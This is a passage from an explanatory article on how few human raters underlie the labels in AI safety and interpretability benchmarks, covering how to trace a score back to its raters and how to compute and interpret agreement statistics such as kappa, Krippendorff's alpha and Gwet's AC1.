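# How few people stand behind the labels in AI safety and interpretability benchmarks, and what that does to the results

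## What human labels do in a benchmark, and why the number of raters matters

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for AI models and a rule for scoring their answers. Developers use the scores to compare models and to decide whether a model is fit for release. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, use their own benchmarks to compare methods. Most of these scores depend at some point on human judgment, where someone read a response and decided that it was harmful, or read two and decided which was better. Often only a few people made these judgments, and other people might have decided differently.

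The most common kind of result is that model A gives unsafe answers less often than model B. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in this way, using an AI model to mark each response safe or unsafe against a checklist for each prompt. To check the AI model's verdicts, the team had three experts label 236 responses and treated the majority label as correct. The AI model matched the majority on 225 of them (95.34%). Experts had also reviewed samples of the prompts and checklists, but the evidence that the verdicts match human judgment comes from the votes of three people. Three other experts might have voted the same way, but the 95.34% doesn't show whether they would, because it measures only agreement with these three.

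### Four jobs for human labels

The simplest use of human labels is direct scoring, where a person gives a response a label or a number and the benchmark uses it as the right answer. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models spot unsafe conversations with companion chatbots, one trained annotator sorted 2,123 conversations into nine categories.

Human labels also record preferences. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt and a person's choice of the better one. Developers train a reward model on many of these pairs to predict which answer people would choose, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and question whether the choices always express a preference.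 Benchmarks reuse the pairs to check whether an AI model picks the answer that people picked.

Much human labelling is now used to validate a model judge, an AI model that scores outputs in place of people. A judge can read tens of thousands of responses, so people label only a validation set, the sample developers use to check the judge. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations to calibrate it, with three clinicians on each, so the judge scored more than a thousand conversations for every one the clinicians reviewed. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), every harm rate comes from a judge that the team checked on 200 responses labelled by two of the paper's authors.

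The remaining use of human labels is in describing what happens inside a model. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as a particular city or an expression of doubt. Researchers train a network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split this activity into many features, few of them active at once. The features have no names after training, so a person or another AI model has to read the passages where a feature is active and describe what they have in common. Human descriptions, or human judgments of whether a description fits, then become the reference for judging automatic descriptions.

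### Items, raters, and the three numbers N, K and R

An item is one thing to be labelled: a response, a pair of responses, a conversation, or a feature. A rater, which many papers call an "annotator", is a person who labels items. The gold label is the single label an item gets when its ratings are combined, usually by majority vote. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) instead use "gold" for labels, often from experts, that a team treats as the truth, and "silver" for a majority vote.

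Three numbers describe the human labels in a dataset: the number of items (N), the number of ratings per item (K), and the number of different raters in the whole dataset (R). *Forest vs Tree* studies how to divide a labelling budget between more items and more ratings per item. Authors tend to report K or R, but seldom both. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) covers 74 papers with original human labels, and 33 of them did not report the number of raters in any form.

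Readers can infer very little about the number of raters (R) from the number of ratings per item (K). Suppose a paper truthfully reports "five ratings per item" for a dataset of 2,000 items, which makes 10,000 ratings in all. R is 500 if each person rated 20 items, but only 5 if the same five people rated everything.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ranks 125 model configurations on how they handle high-risk mental health conversations. Its judge relies on 51,146 human ratings, all made by six clinicians. At least three of them rated each of 151 transcripts, and each rater filled in 107 entries per transcript. The team took the most common answer for each entry, and the principal investigator and a research associate reviewed ties and discrepancies, which gave 16,157 gold labels. N could be 151 transcripts or 16,157 entries, but 151 is the safer guide because 107 entries about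 one conversation are far from 107 separate pieces of evidence. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validates a similar test called VERA-MH, also uses six clinicians, who made 1,350 ratings.

DICES is at the other end, with 123 raters who each judged all 350 of its chatbot conversations for safety. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) call it one of the rare datasets built that way.

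| Human labels in | N | K | R | What they served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AICompanionBench* | 2,123 conversations | 1 | 1 | answer key for testing model judges |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 responses | 2 | 2 | check on the judge behind every harm rate |
| Li and colleagues | 236 responses | 3 | 3 | check on the judge that compared 11 models |
| Vowels and colleagues | 151 transcripts | 3 or more | 6 | calibration of the judge that ranked 125 configurations |
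| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 90 conversations | 3 | 6 | validation of the VERA-MH judge |
| Mock and colleagues | 30 conversations | 3 | 10 | calibration of the judge that scored 32,555 conversations |
| DICES, in Pandita and colleagues | 350 conversations | 123 | 123 | study of disagreement about safety |

Even R can overstate how many people are behind a dataset's labels, because raters rarely share the work equally. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports that crowdsourced language datasets have roughly one contributor per 100 to 1,000 examples, and that a few people produce the vast majority of the examples. Those contributors mostly wrote examples rather than judging them, but a rating project can become just as lopsided. Small pools are also not new. Among the hate-speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 13 had a single rater per example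 at some stage of the labelling.

### Why more items do not make up for few people

If a team rebuilt the same benchmark from scratch, the score would shift a little. Some of the shift would come from the items, since any 200 harmful prompts are a sample of those the team could have written. Some would come from the people, since different raters would judge some responses differently. The rest would come from inconsistent raters, who may call the same response harmful today and acceptable next month.

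Adding items to a benchmark reduces the uncertainty that comes from the items and averages out each rater's random slips. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between raters. *Reliability*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI systems, states that "adding items does nothing if the problem is rater disagreement".

An invented example gives the scale. Suppose raters differ in strictness, so that the share of responses they would call harmful varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A harm rate averaged over five raters then has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of about 4.5 points from the choice of people alone. With 2,000 items and a harm rate near 30%, the choice of items adds only about 1 point. Doubling the items brings that 1 point down to 0.7 and does nothing to the 4.5. (A later section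 gives the general formula.)

The choice of raters affects a comparison between two models somewhat less than it affects a single model's score. If the same people rate both models, a generally strict rater is strict with both, and most of the strictness cancels. Reactions to one model's particular style remain. A rater who thinks a curt refusal harms someone in distress will mark down whichever model refuses curtly, every time it does so.

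An apparent counterexample comes from Korn and Welty (2026), who report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that when the goal is to match the majority vote, adding items helps more than adding raters per item. But they treated the ratings of different items as independent, so in effect each new item came with new raters. Pandita and colleagues dropped that assumption. Using a large set of social media comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20, they simulated comparing a good model with a copy that had 30% of its responses altered at random. Telling the two apart on accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, but 2,500 when it kept the batches and their raters together.

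Inconsistency within a person is the least examined of the three. To measure it, a team has to show raters some items twice, and few teams do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Without repeats, a team cannot tell a rater who holds a different view from one who answers at random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

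Individually consistent raters can still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Each rater's own judgments were highly consistent, but agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was weak, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Since the raters were already consistent, asking them to be more careful would not have helped much.

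### Replacing the panel

Suppose that 60% of some population would call a given response harmful, and that a benchmark takes the majority of three raters picked at random. The panel says "harmful" if all three do, or if exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the gold label is "harmful" 64.8% of the time and "not harmful" the other 35.2%. Now hire a second panel of three. The two panels give the same label if both say "harmful" or both say "not harmful":

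0.648² + 0.352² ≈ 0.544

The panels agree about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Adding raters raises agreement slowly, to only about 63% with 11 raters on each panel.

If 95% of the population would call a response harmful, the majority of a three-person panel will call it harmful 99.3% of the time, and two such panels will agree 98.6% of the time. Three raters are plenty for that item. But it and a more contested item usually get the same gold label, "harmful", and users of the dataset can't tell from the label which is which.

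If a benchmark contains 100 contested responses and 400 clear ones, a new panel would change about 51 of the 500 gold labels, 46 of them on contested items. How much the score moves depends on R. If every item gets its own three raters, changes in one direction largely offset changes in the other, but if the same three people label all 500, a strict trio pushes the contested items towards "harmful" and the changes add up.

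Real items fall across the whole range between these two. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark whose labels came from an AI model, ten people checked each sampled response. Individual raters matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time, and majorities of the ten matched it 82.7% of the time. If raters had been equally likely to match the label on every response, and had answered independently, the majorities would have matched about 89% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that on some responses people were evenly split or mostly disagreed with the label.

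### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures the right thing. *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random cannot be right in any useful way, so a benchmark must be reliable before it can be valid.

Replacing the panel tests reliability. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes how the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff divides reliability into stability (one rater gives the same answer twice), reproducibility (different raters give the same answer) and accuracy (answers are close to a known standard). Harm seldom has a standard outside the human labels, so teams rely on agreement instead. Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, since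 raters can misread the concept or an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Adding more raters of the same kind would not correct that error.

The choice of raters also affects validity. The clinicians who worked with Mock and colleagues judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded real, but no teenagers checked. Vowels and colleagues say that their scores measure how well a conversation follows the rubric, and that a separate study would be needed to show whether people then seek help or feel better. The labeling procedure can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. The single annotator for *AICompanionBench* reviewed the first labels while looking at six AI models' predictions, then decided the final ones. Wherever the annotator accepted a model's wrong prediction, the answer key contains that mistake, and a judge that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

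## Finding out how many people labelled a benchmark

A reader needs K and R for the labels behind a result to tell whether another panel would have given the same result. One number may be in the methods section and the other in an appendix or only in the data. If a model judge did the scoring, the reader also has to trace the judge back to the people whose labels it relies on.

### Tracing a score back to people

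The trace starts from the published number and works backwards.

1. Find the decision that the score adds up. An unsafe-response rate, for example, is a count of separate verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Find out who made those verdicts. If people did, go to step 4. If a model judge did, look for the human labels that its developers checked it against.
3. Describe that validation set: how many responses it has, how many different prompts, and which models wrote the responses. Fifty answers to one prompt test a judge much less than answers to fifty prompts.
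4. Look for the number of ratings per item (K), and check whether it is the same for every item.
5. Look for the number of different raters (R), and for how many items each of them rated.
6. Find out who the raters were, how the team recruited and trained them, and what they knew about the study.
7. Find out what happened to the items they disagreed on. The team may have taken a majority vote, let an expert decide, talked until everyone agreed, or thrown the items out.

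People may also have chosen the prompts or written the rubric, and those choices need a trace of their own.

One paper often contains several labelling tasks done by different people. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of human labelling from 1,603 papers on language technology, and found 2,667 separate tasks. For example, the "five trained annotators" who built a dataset in section 3 of a paper may not have produced the labels that validate the judge in section 5. The team instructed the model to keep reading after the first passage on annotation and to check the tables. Human readers should do the same, because agreement figures are often in the tables and not in the prose.

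Data files can supply information that the paper's text leaves out. The most useful files have one row per rating, with an item number, a code for the rater and the label. Counting rows per item gives K, counting different codes gives R, and the busiest rater's share of the rows shows how unevenly the work was divided. A file with one row per item and columns headed "annotator 1", "annotator 2" and "annotator 3" is easy to misread, because a single column often holds labels from more than one person, possibly dozens. A file with only the gold labels gives neither K nor R.

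Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce parts of a 2023 paper on online attacks by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Fourteen people, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, labelled 15,000 comments, with three people labelling each comment. That makes 45,000 ratings, or about 3,200 per person. Haber and colleagues also describe the raters' ages, nationalities and languages, and report that all three raters agreed on only 49.4% of comments. Most of the information needed to trace the labels, including the low agreement, fits on a page.

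### Warning signs

When a paper's authors are the raters, they know what result they hope for and have usually discussed the rubric at length. High agreement between them shows that the people who wrote the rubric can apply it, which is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used two of its authors as raters, though it at least discloses this.

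Dropping disputed items makes both the raters and the judge look better. Suppose raters agree on 160 of 200 responses and split on 40, which a third person then settles. A judge that matches the final label on 95% of the agreed items and 60% of the disputed ones is right on 176 of the 200, or 88%. If the team drops the 40, it can truthfully report 95%. Careful teams also drop hard cases. Kunilovskaya and colleagues began with 61 papers for checking their AI model and kept 41. They left out papers where a third annotator could not settle how many labelling tasks there were, and papers with more than three tasks that were hard to annotate. Their accuracy figures therefore describe only the clearer papers, although the model was later used on unclear ones too.

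An agreement figure for part of the data applies to the rest only if the team picked that part at random and the same people labelled everything else in the same way.

The last sign is that the dataset has no rater identifiers. Without them, nobody can count the raters, see whether one was unusually strict, or recalculate the score without that person's labels. Anonymous codes are enough for this, so privacy is rarely a reason to omit identifiers.

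### A worked trace: the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs shared AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 264 harmful prompts from 11 hazard categories, first plainly and then as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

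| Step | What Maple and colleagues report | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Score | unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% | |
| Model judge | a group of AI models, which passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones | which models |
| Validation set | 859 responses from 12 models, based on 15 prompts | how the prompts were spread over the hazards |
| Ratings per item (K) | 9 for 40 responses, 1 for the other 819 | |
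| Different raters (R) | at least 9 | whether one person or several labelled the 819 |
| Who they were | | occupation, recruitment, link to the project |
| Disagreements | | how nine verdicts on a response became one label |

For the 819, "a single human reviewer" could mean one person who labelled them all, or several people who each labelled some. If one person labelled them all, that person's idea of harm determines 95% of the answer key, and the nine reviewers on the other 40 hardly affect it.

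On the 40 shared responses, reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores that determine it. Reviewers scored each response from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and on how much practical help it gives. In nine of the 11 categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so two reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and a disagreement between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the verdict.

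Maple and colleagues do not name the coefficient, and a good deal depends on it. If 0.88 is the plain share of matching verdicts, some of it is luck: when 80% of verdicts are "safe", two reviewers guessing in those proportions match 68% of the time. It could also be a coefficient that already corrects for chance, which would be much better news. Or it could be the reliability of the nine reviewers' average. In that case the usual formula for averaged ratings (Spearman–Brown) gives the reliability of one reviewer as

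0.88 / (9 − 8 × 0.88) ≈ 0.45

and one reviewer is what each of the 819 other responses got. The 40 were also "an initial subset", which may or may not resemble what came later.

The validation set has 859 responses but only 15 prompts, little more than one for each of the 11 hazard categories. It also lacks two of the benchmark's 12 attacks, which the team added later. The published results leave out only one attack, so they include at least one on which nobody compared the judge with people.

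The judge's error rates found in step 3 are also inconsistent with the published scores. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses should report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even one that never gives an unsafe answer, but the benchmark's averages are 11.08% and 18.65%. The validation responses must therefore differ from the benchmark's, perhaps because more of them were borderline, and using these error rates to correct the scores would give meaningless results. The team also used the 859 labels to choose among candidate judges and describes no separate set for measuring the chosen judge's errors. Using the same labels for both usually makes a judge look better than it is.

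Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the single-reviewer labels limit how accurate the judge can be, advise against reading the unsafe rates as precise, and plan a larger set with reviewers' disagreements resolved for version 1.1. They also plan to include responses from more models, because labels seemed to vary more between the models that wrote the responses than between reviewers. But only 40 responses allow a direct comparison of reviewers, so it is too early to conclude that the choice of reviewer matters little.

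Outside readers cannot trace the labels any further, because MLCommons shares the annotations only with authorised auditors and researchers. It does this because publishing the prompts could help attackers and let developers train on the test. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts and responses, but a weaker one to withhold the ratings, since a table of item numbers, rater codes and verdicts would reveal no prompts. Such a table would fill most of the gaps on R and K.

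### How often the information is missing

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched conference papers and preprints by keyword and read in batches until no new patterns appeared. Of the benchmarks, 198 (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

That figure includes any benchmark that named a source of variation, even if it only remarked that a model answers differently from one run to the next. The share that acknowledges uncertainty in its human labels could be much lower, and the share that carries that uncertainty into the score lower still. Benchmarks that took practical steps mostly used voting among raters or reported agreement, and only some gave confidence intervals.

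The review itself also relies on few people. One author coded each benchmark and a second checked the result, rather than both coding independently, and the review reports no agreement figure. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their exact counts as indicative. They also built a small demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, and its model judge matched expert judgment on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 88%.

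Kunilovskaya and colleagues give figures for K and R in language technology in general. The papers they examined come from the field's main conferences and one journal.

| Share of labelling tasks that report | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| where the raters came from | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| number of items | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| ratings per item (K) | 69% | 63% | 65% |
| number of different raters (R) | 49% | 68% | 63% |
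| an agreement measure | 34% | 42% | 40% |
| items per rater | 16% | 25% | 23% |
| training of raters | 13% | 21% | 19% |

More than a third of tasks lack K, and more than a third lack R. No agreement measure is given for 60% of tasks, though for some of these none is possible because only one person rated each item or people wrote free text. About three quarters describe no method for resolving disagreements, though some had no disagreements to resolve. These figures are approximate, because the AI model's answers exactly matched the labels people had settled together on only 69% of tasks for K, 72% for R and 84% for the agreement measure. A shift of a few percentage points between periods, like the fall for K, may not reflect a real change, but the rise for R is large.

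In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their annotation. Reporting was already improving by then and improved more slowly afterwards, so the checklist does not seem to have caused a jump.

Papers document human ratings of model output less well than the labelling of new datasets. They more often leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control, and the gap lasted throughout the eight years. Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not establish why, but they raise the possibility that authors do some of the rating themselves without saying so. Authors are the stated raters in 9% of all tasks. Another, simpler reason is probably that the labels are the product of a dataset paper, and other teams will want to know where they came from before using them. In an evaluation paper, the labels may be a few hundred ratings that the authors collected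 late and described in a paragraph, in support of a claim about something else. The human check on a model judge is usually a rating task of this kind, and many safety scores now depend on such checks.

Papers on explaining models often have no human participants to count. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, which covers methods meant to make a model's decisions understandable to people. In 253 of these, the title or abstract had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people read each of the 253 and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254. Thirteen of the 128 don't give the number of participants.

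The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed any study described only in the body of a paper, and its search phrases did not include "user study". Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested explanations on users, a higher share but still a minority.

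### What a gap in the record means

Missing information does not show that a team skipped the work, because the team may have trained its raters for a week and cut the description to fit a page limit. Kunilovskaya and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, which they treat as evidence of poor transparency rather than poor practice. The authors may be able to give the number of raters in a one-line email, but until they do, the right entry for R is "unknown".

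A team may also collect few ratings for a good reason, which is to spare its reviewers. Labelling for safety benchmarks means reading about child abuse, suicide and violence, sometimes hundreds of times, and repeated exposure to abusive material can harm reviewers. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one triples this reading. But that is a reason to collect fewer ratings, not to use fewer people. If one reviewer did label all 819 single-rated responses for Maple and colleagues, nine reviewers could have labelled 91 each instead, with no increase in the total reading. If the team had assigned the responses at random, it could also have seen which reviewers were stricter than others.

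## Measuring how far raters agree

You can calculate how often raters gave the same answer from a file with one row per rating. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs that match, so if two of three people call a response unsafe, one of the three pairs matches.

Because raters sometimes match by luck, most agreement statistics compare the observed agreement (A) with the agreement expected by chance (E):

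(A − E) / (1 − E)

A chance-corrected agreement statistic is 1 when raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that nobody can observe chance agreement directly. It is calculated using an assumption about how people would label if they ignored the items, and the statistics differ mainly in that assumption.

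### Choosing a statistic for the data

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who each give every item one label. Its E, the agreement expected by chance, depends on how often each rater uses each label. If one rater calls 30% of responses unsafe and the other 10%, they would both say "unsafe" on 3% of responses by chance and both say "safe" on 63%, so E is 0.66.

Fleiss's kappa takes any number of raters, and different people can rate different items, but every item needs the same number of ratings (K). For one item, the observed agreement is

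Σ r(r − 1) / (K(K − 1))

where r is the number of raters who chose a particular label and the sum runs over the labels. A is the average over all items. For E, Fleiss's kappa pools everyone's ratings and adds up the squared share of each label. If 20% of all ratings are "unsafe", E is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

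Observed disagreement is how much ratings of the same item differ, and expected disagreement is how much ratings drawn from the whole dataset differ, regardless of item. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 ratings contain fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.10, which means the pair's 60% agreement was only slightly better than chance.

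Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, because it uses every item that has at least two. When Zapf, Castell and colleagues deleted half the ratings at random from simulated datasets in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016), alpha barely changed. Fleiss's kappa, which has to discard incomplete items, was off by more than 20%. In real datasets, though, ratings may not be missing at random, for example if raters skip the most distressing responses. Alpha also can't use items that only one person rated, such as the 819 single-rated responses in the MLCommons validation set.

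On an ordered scale, such as harm from 0 to 3, a disagreement between 0 and 3 should count for more than one between 0 and 1. Alpha does this by weighting each disagreement by a squared distance, and weighted kappa does something similar for two raters. Treating the scale as ordered can change the result a great deal. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.48 when the points were treated as unrelated labels and 0.76 when they were treated as ordered, because most disagreements were only one step apart. If a benchmark later reduces the scale to "safe" or "unsafe", raters who are one step apart can end up with opposite labels, so the team should also measure agreement on those two labels.

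For continuous scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters scoring higher than others overall, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. Suppose the three variances are 4, 1 and 3. The ICC for one rater's scores is 4/8 = 0.50. For the average of five raters, the last two variances are divided by five, which gives 4/4.8 = 0.83. A "consistency" version leaves out V(raters) and gives 4/7 = 0.57 for one rater. All three figures describe the same ratings, so readers need to know which version a paper used to interpret "ICC = 0.83".

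Cronbach's alpha and Krippendorff's alpha are different statistics. Hayes and Krippendorff warn that Cronbach's alpha measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together. If one rater always scores three points higher than the other, the two can get a perfect Cronbach's alpha even though they never give the same score.

| Data | Statistic |
|---|---|
| two raters, unordered labels, no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
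| two raters, ordered scale, no gaps | weighted kappa |
| any number of raters, unordered labels, equal ratings per item | Fleiss's kappa |
| any number of raters, gaps, any kind of scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| continuous scores | ICC, or Krippendorff's alpha with numerical distances |
| unordered labels, one of them very common | Gwet's AC1 (explained below), next to kappa or alpha |

### Why 92% agreement can give a kappa of 0.29 or 0.84

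Suppose two raters label 100 responses from a mostly safe model. They both call 90 safe and 2 unsafe. They split on the other 8, and each rater calls 4 of those unsafe. Each rater has then said "unsafe" 6 times, so

E = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Now suppose the model gives unsafe answers about half the time. The raters agree that 46 responses are safe and 46 are unsafe. They disagree on the other 8, with each rater calling four of them unsafe, as before. Raw agreement is still 92%, but each rater has now used each label 50 times, so E is 0.5 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84.

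The lower figure reflects a real weakness in the evidence, because nearly all the agreement in the mostly safe set is on safe responses. When one rater said "unsafe", the other agreed in only 2 of 6 cases, compared with 46 of 50 in the balanced set. The mostly safe set gives little reason to think that the two people recognise the same harms.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, sees the low kappa as a fault in the statistic and proposes AC1 instead. AC1 has the same form but a different E. With p as the share of "unsafe" among all ratings, E is 2p(1 − p). (For C labels, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by C − 1.) In the mostly safe set E is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and

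AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

In the balanced set AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right label or guesses, and that guesses fall evenly on the two labels. Frequent guessing would therefore produce many "unsafe" labels, so if there are few, raters rarely guessed and most of their agreement is genuine. Gwet tested this on simulated data in which 95% of items belonged to one category and raters guessed 5% of the time. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while Gwet's AC1 was within 1% of it. But the "true" reliability came from the same model, in which raters who don't guess are always right.

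That assumption is doubtful for harm labels, since an inattentive rater may click "safe" by default. Suppose two raters read nothing and each mark a random 6% of responses unsafe. They would agree on 88.7% of responses, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.87. Menzner and Leidner mention this property of AC1, and cite Vach and Gerke's conclusion that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is estimated. Kappa measures how well raters tell items apart in a particular dataset, while AC1 estimates how much of their agreement is free of guessing, given Gwet's assumption about how raters guess.

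Harm is usually the rare label, because developers train models to avoid it. This rarity can lower kappa even if the raters are just as accurate. The table below applies Gwet's formulas to two raters who make independent mistakes and each correctly label 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe ones.

| Responses that are truly unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | One rater's "unsafe" labels that are correct |
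|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

So a team that tests a safer model with the same raters should expect a lower kappa, and kappas from datasets with different harm rates aren't comparable. The fall in kappa is still informative, because "unsafe" labels become less trustworthy as harm gets rarer. AC1 rises over the same range. Kraemer and colleagues made the related point in 2002 that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the subjects are very similar. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts this with Gwet's view.

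If one rater gives every item the same label, kappa is exactly 0 when the other rater varies at all, and undefined (0 divided by 0) when the other rater also gives every item that label. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a project that tracks AI harms through social media. Two annotators checked samples from each stage and judged most of them correct. The paper attributes the zeros to the skewed labels and cites high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. The skew does explain the zeros, but a rater who never varies gives no evidence that they can spot an error.

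Percent agreement is even more misleading when raters can tick several categories, as many lists of harms allow. Menzner and Leidner describe three people who labelled news sentences with any of 31 types of bias. On one sentence, the first person chose two types and the other two people chose neither. Agreement was still 89%, because everyone had left most of the 31 boxes empty. Adding irrelevant categories would raise the figure further.

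Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic before seeing the results, then reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative statistic. For two raters and two labels, it is easiest to print the four counts (here 90, 2, 4 and 4), from which a reader can calculate everything in this section. With more labels or raters, it also helps to break the results down by item, label and rater, because the computational linguist Ron Artstein warns that a single coefficient can hide variation between them.

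### Putting an interval on the statistic

The kappa of 0.29 depends heavily on the two responses that both raters called unsafe. If one rater had called one of them safe, kappa would have been 0.13. A quick formula for the standard error is

√(A(1 − A) / N) / (1 − E) = 0.0271 / 0.1128 = 0.24

which gives a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.76. The formula treats E as known, although E comes from the same 100 responses. The fuller formula that Gwet gives for kappa produces an interval from −0.07 to 0.65. Either way, the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance and with fairly good agreement. In the balanced set, 100 responses are enough for an interval of 0.73 to 0.95.

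*Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, recommends, as a rule of thumb, enough data for at least five chance agreements on each label. Rare harms therefore require many more responses. Two raters who each label half the responses "unsafe" need 20 responses to expect five chance agreements on that label. If they each use it for 6% of responses, they need about 1,400.

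The bootstrap gives an interval without a special formula, and works for every statistic in this section:

1. Arrange the data with one row per item and all its ratings in that row.
2. Draw N rows at random with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the statistic from these rows, including the chance term.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and sort the results.
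5. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For the mostly safe set, this gives a range for kappa of about −0.05 to 0.64. Around 13% of the draws contain neither of the two responses that the raters agreed were unsafe, and in those draws kappa is zero or slightly negative.

Some common software computes confidence intervals without resampling whole items. Hayes and Krippendorff's program for Krippendorff's alpha resamples pairs of ratings instead and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals made this way contained the true value only about 60% of the time. For Fleiss's kappa, many programs use a variance formula that *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows to be invalid for confidence intervals. Zapf and colleagues also advise against that formula and recommend resampling whole items.

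Resampling items keeps the same raters in every draw, so the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items. In an example from Gwet (2008), *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, nine psychologists sorted 40 images of adolescents into five stages of physical development, with a kappa of 0.62. Leaving out one of the psychologists would have raised it to 0.69. The choice of images contributed a standard error of 0.045 and the choice of psychologists 0.055. Counting both widened the 95% interval from 0.53–0.71 to 0.48–0.77, which no longer excluded 0.50.

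Most safety benchmarks have fewer than nine raters. By Gwet's formula, three raters who vary as much as these nine would contribute a standard error of nearly 10 points. But three raters are too few to show how much raters vary, and two are worse because they give only one pair to compare. Resampling the raters as well as the items doesn't help, because with two raters, half the draws pick the same person twice and count as perfect agreement. A team with two or three raters can still report an item bootstrap, but should state that it describes agreement between those particular people.

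### Where the cut-offs come from

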